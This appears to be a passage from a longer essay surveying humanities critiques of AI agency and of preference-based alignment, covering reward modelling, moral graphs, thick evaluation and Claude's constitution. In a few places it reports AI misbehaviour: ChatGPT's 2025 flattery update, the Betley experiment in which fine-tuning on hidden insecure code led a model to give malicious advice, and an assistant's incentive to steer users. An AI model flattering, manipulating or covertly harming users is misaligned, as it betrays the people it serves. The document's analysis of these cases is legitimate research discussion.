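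The literary scholar Ted Underwood thinks AI enthusiasts are wrong to find the comparison disappointing. He argues that people became so much more powerful than bonobos because of language more than raw intelligence, so a new way to work with culture is a large achievement. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood writes about chatbots that run their own social media accounts and keep notes on the people they meet. He compares them to puppets on someone's lap because each depends on a human patron who pays for the computer and sets its policies.

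Birhane and the psychologist Marek McGann deny that models use language the way people do. In *Large Models of What?* (2024) they criticise two assumptions behind claims that models do: that a language is a complete thing which a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. In their view, speaking is something living bodies do together, with something at stake. People on video sites, for example, invent words together, such as "unalive" for "kill", so that moderation software will not hide their posts from the people they want to reach.

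A model can learn "unalive" from examples and use it correctly. Birhane and McGann can reply that the model has no post to lose, which seems right. But that reply describes what language is to a speaker, and no test score could count against it. An engineer therefore can't use their theory to predict which tasks a model will fail at, and it is more useful for judging whether a chatbot can be someone's friend than whether it can translate a contract.

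### Who answers for an agent?

Other researchers hold that capable models are agents in the ordinary sense. In 2023 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discussed a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on a language model. One inhabitant, given the idea of a Valentine's Day party, invited others and decorated the café. The simplest way to predict her next actions was to suppose that she wanted a party and believed it was on the 14th. Several leading theories require little more than that for something to have beliefs and desires. In a paper on harms the same year, Alan Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree, depending on features such as how far ahead a system plans.

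In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle call this incoherent. They take from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman the idea that agency involves both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame an agent, grant it rights and expect it to meet obligations. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of an agent from the 1990s and found nothing on accountability in five of them, including Russell and Norvig's. The sixth was by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who thought that an agent might owe another a favour.

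They ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return. They argue that if the question sounds absurd, the agent has no real agency, and on this basis they predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". But a company that wants its software fixed overnight will not reject an agent because it doesn't exchange presents. A cat stalking a bird is also an agent in the ordinary sense, though nobody expects it to justify its actions.

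Much of the dispute disappears if one separates flexibility from accountability. METR and ARC Prize measure part of what Timaite and Castelle call flexibility, and those measurements are still meaningful when accountability is missing. But no score on either test can determine who is to blame when an agent deletes a customer's files. The part of the critique about accountability therefore still applies to language models, and would apply to a more capable model too.

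California allowed Cruise to run driverless cars in San Francisco, then suspended the company's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise lost permission to run the cars without drivers, although the software could do everything it had done before. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to license AI agents in a similar way. They worry that companies that persuade the public their products act on their own will also persuade it to blame the products.

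## Preferences and values in AI alignment, 2016–2026

A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, or with an insult, because people often do. Companies therefore train it again to give answers that people consider good. The methods come mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with what they value. A model that acts, reads the result and tries again has little in common with the classical planner, but this second round of training brings back the idea of the rational agent, now as a description of the model's users. Engineers assume that people's values are a ranking of outcomes, that people's choices reveal the ranking, and that a good system achieves the highest-ranked outcome it can.

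In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described ideal alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both act to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from her actions.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A year later Paul Christiano and colleagues made a version of this practical. People easily recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. So a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores any clip, and the robot learned by trial and error to raise its score. It could do backflips after about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning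 from human feedback, to make GPT-3 follow instructions, with about 40 contractors comparing its answers.

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answers *A* and *B* have scores *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, the probability that a rater prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

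Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about her business plan, which is bad. A blunt answer lists the flaws and tells her that the business will fail. A gentle answer starts with the part that could work and asks what she expects to pay in rent. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the blunt answer. The formula gives 0.6 when the gap between the scores is

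$$r_{\text{blunt}} - r_{\text{gentle}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The raters had reasons, but the reward model receives only their choices. Very different reasons could have produced the same 0.41:

| Why the raters split | What a good adviser would do |
|---|---|
| 60 people always want frankness and 40 always want tact | Find out which she wants |
| Every rater finds the choice close and might answer differently tomorrow | Give either answer |
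| All 100 agree that she needs frankness if she is about to borrow money and encouragement if this is a school exercise, and 60 of them pictured the loan | Ask whether she has signed anything |

The next stage of training can also erase the minority's preference. A model that only maximised the score would always be blunt. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which reduces this effect. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained one will give them in the ratio *e*<sup>0.41/*λ*</sup> to 1, where *λ* is the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 1, the trained model is blunt 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. With a weight of 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and the model is blunt 98% of the time.

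### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this way of thinking "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
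3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the claim about behaviour because people make systematic mistakes, whereas Bradley and Terry's formula allows only for random ones. A system cannot work out both what someone wants and what mistakes she tends to make from her choices alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits a person who pursues what she wants and a person who consistently pursues the opposite of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, an idea close to Simon's bounded rationality.

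They also doubt that a single number can represent what people want. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she will probably be poor and a richer country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet an extra £100 on one side would probably not decide the choice, as it would if she were merely indifferent. Christiano's raters could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers then left that pair out of the data.

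Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that people construct preferences from reasons. "Preferable" means only that one thing is better than another, while words such as "honest" and "helpful", which philosophers call thick, describe an act as well as evaluate it. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate the options by each thick concept separately, weigh the concepts against each other if the context allows it, and then choose. A system built this way could record that a blunt answer was franker and a gentle one kinder, and could weigh the two qualities differently once it learned more about the situation.

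The argument for expected utility as a standard of rationality often relies on a trick called a money pump. Suppose a woman has no preference between living in a democracy and living in a richer country, and agrees to swap the first for the second. She also has no preference between the richer country and the democracy minus £100, so she swaps again. She is back where she started with £100 less. Defenders of the theory conclude that rational preferences have no such gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that she can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule works, but it makes her choice depend on her past, and some decision theorists think only future outcomes should count.

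Gaps in an AI system's preferences might even make it safer. Suppose an assistant usually scores 9 for a summary and 5 for legal research. If it maximises its total score, it has an incentive to persuade a lawyer to ask for summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a system that ranks outcomes only within a series of instructions and has no preference between one series and another, so it gains nothing by steering the user. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

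A system that serves one person must deal with changes in her preferences, which may come from learning, reflection or the system's own influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly form their preferences through interacting with the system. If so, measuring how well a system satisfies preferences cannot show whether it respects its users or has taught them to want what it offers. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and later said that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Its engineers found the fault by ordinary means and did not need a theory of value to see that users had rewarded something bad for them.

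Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to the system's role. A good assistant, for instance, does not pretend to know which of two hard choices is better, and may refuse to help its user hurt someone else. They point out that raters already apply such standards, because engineers usually ask them which answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which one they personally prefer. This makes their position more plausible but less disruptive, since an engineer could accept it and change only how she describes her work.

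The argument for adding up many people's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if everyone satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and so does the system, and the system always prefers what everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi's proof requires everyone's preferences to be complete, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that they are. Reward learning also does not follow Harsanyi's formula. They cite a proof by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that reward learning amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how well it does against all the others.

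This matters in the business plan example if engineers add a flattering answer. The 60 raters rank the answers blunt, gentle, flattering, and the other 40 rank them gentle, flattering, blunt. If every pair comes up equally often, the blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The gentle one wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the flattering one, or 70% overall. Adding an answer that no rater ranked first has given the gentle answer the highest score, although 60 raters still prefer the blunt one.

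Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards instead. For example, copyright holders might be able to veto stories copied from their books, even if most users say they would enjoy them. Negotiating every case would be slow, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use quicker approximations to what the parties would agree on. The paper draws on contractualist moral philosophy, which judges a rule by whether the people affected could agree to it, and on psychological evidence that people use similar shortcuts. This work changes the proposed objective for AI systems but has not yet changed any product.

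### Can a utility function hold any value?

A defender of utility can reply that none of this counts against utility functions themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences are consistent in the required way has a utility function, whatever she cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a reward that accumulates moment by moment cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the record of each moment includes the promise. But a utility function over whole histories can give a higher value to those in which she keeps her promise. A chatbot's reward model similarly scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it. If the woman mentions the loan, and enough raters have compared answers to people with loans, the model can learn that bluntness suits her.

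That answers the complaint about promises well, but it doesn't help much with learning what someone values, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour perfectly. Predicting what she will do when the shop has pears requires knowing or guessing why she wanted apples. The theorem also requires preferences to be complete, so it does not cover the woman who cannot compare the two countries.

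An experiment outside preference learning suggests that reasons affect what a model learns. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Training did not have this effect when the users said they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's answers were insecure in both cases, but the request gave them a different meaning. The experiment is better evidence for keeping context than most of the critics' arguments because it measured how a change of context affected a model.

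Preferences also have a political defence, since an engineer in San Francisco has no obvious right to decide how a stranger should live, and a score based on other people's choices is at least not the engineer's own opinion. Jan Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their version of reward learning was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. But engineers choose the raters, write their instructions and decide which answers to compare, and the example of the flattering answer shows that the choice of answers alone can change which answer raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful, writing that their method matched GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

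Still, the political defence has some force against the critics. Anyone who overrules what people say they want needs to explain what gives them the authority to do so. Raters can also surprise a designer, which her own theory of the good will seldom do.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common these assumptions are. The team, which includes Birhane, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found no definition or description of values in 79% of the papers. 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% specified whose values were meant.

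The first of these figures is embarrassing for the field, but the figures for preferences and utility are less informative than they look. Smart and colleagues found their papers by collecting work that cited four well-known ones. All four are about learning from human preferences, so the papers citing them were bound to include a lot of work on that subject. The sample also covers only 2016 to 2024. IEAI (2026), a brief from an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, still describes most widely used systems as depending on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values.

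### Asking 500 Americans what they care about

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the reasons that preference comparisons leave out. They took their definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who also wrote a book with Dreyfus. A value, in this sense, is a criterion a person uses when choosing that matters to her beyond making the right choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but she values a place quiet enough for a real conversation.

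Two people who both say they value honesty may therefore have different values. One attends to how strong her evidence is, and the other to how the listener might misunderstand her. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote each value on a card, as a short list of things to attend to. Their study, with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics, went as follows:

1. Each participant picked one of three divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
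2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about how the chatbot should respond. If she answered with a slogan, it asked about choices she had made herself, or about someone she admired, and what that person would pay attention to.
3. The program turned her answers into a card, which she could correct.
4. She read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.
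5. If most participants agreed, the program drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The best value for a situation was found with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if people think it improves on other values that rank highly. With simple voting, an unusual but wise value gets votes only from people who have encountered it. On abortion, a value from a woman who had considered having one rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

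About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not won. People who began with a slogan were as likely as others to feel that their card expressed what they cared about.

These answers show that people accept the process, but not that the graph contains wisdom. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain, so participants judged each change after reading an argument for it. A fairer test would show half of them the same pair of values with a story in which the change is reversed. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could bias the process.

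They also wanted the values to apply to new situations. Participants chose cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%), and they count this as a success. But advice on abortion and advice on a boy who won't do his homework might seem to call for different values, so the cards may just be general enough to suit almost any question.

In this study, Klingefjord and colleagues gave engineers a new kind of data to collect and a new target, but left training a model on that target to later work. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had tried something simpler, asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues make fun of some of the winning rules, such as "The AI should be fun." Although such rules were vague, Anthropic trained a model on the public's set, and that model did slightly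 better on a standard test for social bias than one that followed the company's own rules.

### Acting as people do in such situations

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing preference with appropriateness. In their theory, people mostly decide by recognising what kind of situation they are in and what someone like them does there. The brain completes a familiar pattern, somewhat as a language model continues a text, and other people's approval and disapproval maintain these patterns. For example, a guest may leave the last of the milk because that is what guests do, without calculating how disappointed her hosts would be if she finished it.

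The theory explains why a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant is wrong for a bank's. Its idea of a "logic of appropriateness" resembles Dreyfus's views but comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. March had earlier written a book on organisations with Simon. So far the theory is an account of human behaviour with advice for companies, and it has not given engineers a new training objective. It also needs a way to criticise customs, because a system that learned what was once considered appropriate in many offices would have asked the only woman in a meeting to take the notes.

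*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, brought together the developers of the moral graph and some of the critics of aligning AI with preferences. They argue that aligning AI systems with their operators is not enough, because a system that does exactly what a social media company wants may still harm people if the company profits from keeping them online. They want to align institutions as well, and for this they propose "thick models of value". These would give values a definite structure, so that a program could distinguish a lasting commitment from a passing wish and apply that commitment in new circumstances.

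The proposal draws openly on the humanities, citing Taylor, the philosopher Ruth Chang on hard choices, and "Rational Fools", the 1977 essay in which Amartya Sen objected that economists expect one ranking to describe a person's interests, choices and moral commitments. Like the work on appropriateness, it has not yet changed any system. It also depends on structured values working better than ordinary prose, which engineers could test. One team could train a model on values cards, and another could train one on plain transcripts of the same interviews. The people interviewed could then judge which model advises them better on a question that neither team had seen.

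### Pictures, workshops and a funding call

Evaluation may be an easier place to begin, because a company can change how it tests a model without changing how it trains one. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made "thick description" famous in 1973 with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A boy who winks and a boy whose eyelid twitches make the same movement, which is all a thin description records. A thick description explains that the first boy is sharing a joke.

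In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to image generators. They held workshops in South Asia where people discussed AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. If someone asks a generator for a wedding in Lahore, an ordinary evaluation might check whether the picture matches the request and shows the right clothes. Someone who has attended such weddings might notice that everything is correct but the picture looks like a tourist advertisement, or that the family is far too poor for the hall.

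Qadri and colleagues conclude that thin tests alone cannot measure how well a picture represents a culture, and they want developers to use thick ones as well. This change to evaluation draws directly on anthropology. Workshop participants can say that a picture is wrong, which makes the method stricter than the evaluation of the office mood display, where even a misreading could count as a success. But a workshop costs far more than an automatic score, and a developer who improves a model in response to one still has to find out whether people who weren't there notice an improvement.

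In Britain the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, has tried to organise such work on a larger scale. *Doing AI Differently* (2025), a white paper from its project of the same name, calls for the humanities, arts and qualitative social sciences to be integral to AI development. At a project workshop at the Royal Academy of Engineering in March 2025, more than 70 researchers discussed themes such as "interpretive technologies" and "alternative AI architectures" (Gray 2025). Drew Hemment, who leads the institute's work on interpretive technologies, told the Lloyd's Register Foundation that AI systems often fail "when nuance and context matter most".

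Engineers can agree with humanist critiques of the rational agent and still not know how to apply them. These critiques have changed who gets money and invitations more than they have changed any program. UKRI, Britain's research funding body, invited applications under *Shaping AI design through the humanities* for a "sandpit", an intensive workshop where researchers from different fields devise projects together. This could remove an obstacle that critics have complained about for decades, since a historian with funding can join a design team at the start. Whether this changes what the team builds will depend on the project.

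### Judgement and rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's approach had the most direct effect on a widely used product. From 2023 the company trained its Claude models with a list of principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, traces the list to sources as different as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. One principle, according to Fortune (2026), was to choose the least racist or sexist response. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a document of about 80 pages that explains its reasons.

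Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favours cultivating a model's good judgement over giving it clear rules. Its example of a bad rule is to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject. A model that learned to do this even when it didn't help the person might also learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model more predictable, and it keeps a few absolute ones, such as a rule against helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

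This is close to what the Dreyfus brothers wrote about experts, who no longer need the rules that beginners follow. But Anthropic's stated reason is that it expects a model that has learned in training why it should do something to handle unforeseen cases better. Betley's experiment gives some support to this, and an engineer could accept it without having a view on Wittgenstein. The resemblance may not be an accident, since the document's main author, Amanda Askell, is a philosopher, but the company does not base its argument on philosophers' work.

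The constitution changes both the training data and the objective. According to Anthropic, Claude models use it to write training conversations and to rank possible answers, so its reasons are again turned into rankings. Unlike the 100 raters, however, whoever or whatever ranks the answers to the woman with the business plan now has a written account of why frankness matters and when tact does. It remains uncertain how closely the trained model follows that account. An outsider can check whether a model obeyed a rule, but two reasonable readers of the constitution may disagree about whether an answer showed good judgement.

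Some critics in 2026 were more concerned with the public role of Claude's constitution. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, point to Anthropic's statement that it wrote the document mainly for Claude. A national constitution is also addressed to citizens, who can use it against their government. Claude's users can quote Anthropic's reasons in a complaint, but they have no court to take it to.

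### Who chooses the interpreters?

Values that keep their context are hard to measure, and Smart and colleagues unintentionally provided some evidence of this. They judged that only 3% of the 94 papers they examined had a thick idea of value. But team members agreed on whether a paper was thick or thin just 52.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% on whether it was about preferences or principles. If five critics cannot consistently apply a definition they wrote together, a company will struggle to use it as a test. Ouyang's contractors agreed about 73% of the time when comparing a chatbot's answers. High agreement is not enough either, since raters can agree on an answer because it flatters all of them.

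People also disagree about the values themselves. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects both preferences and negotiated standards, because parties who hold harmful values may approve those values even through a fair procedure. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can override. This would address the case of an office where everyone thinks the woman should take the notes, but it leaves open who sets the minimum, and people who disagree about abortion will probably disagree about that as well.

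Every proposal also gives a person or a model the power to interpret. In the moral graph, GPT-4 had some of that power because it wrote the cards and the stories. In a workshop on pictures of weddings, the researchers decide whom to invite. Preference learning has the same problem with its raters, but its defenders can say that each rater has only a small influence, whereas the author of a card or a constitution chooses the words that everyone else must work with. The critics' best answer is that people can inspect written reasons and dispute them, for example by objecting to a sentence about tact, while a gap of 0.41 contains no reasons to dispute.

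Being able to read the reasons does not give anyone the power to change them. In March 2026 the legal scholar Yuval Shany examined Claude's constitution in light of two events of the preceding weeks, treating both as tests of Anthropic's commitment to legal and ethical standards (Shany 2026). Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over the limits the company had placed on the use of Claude, and the US military had reportedly used Claude in choosing targets in its war with Iran. The people most likely to suffer from the outcome of the dispute had no part in it.
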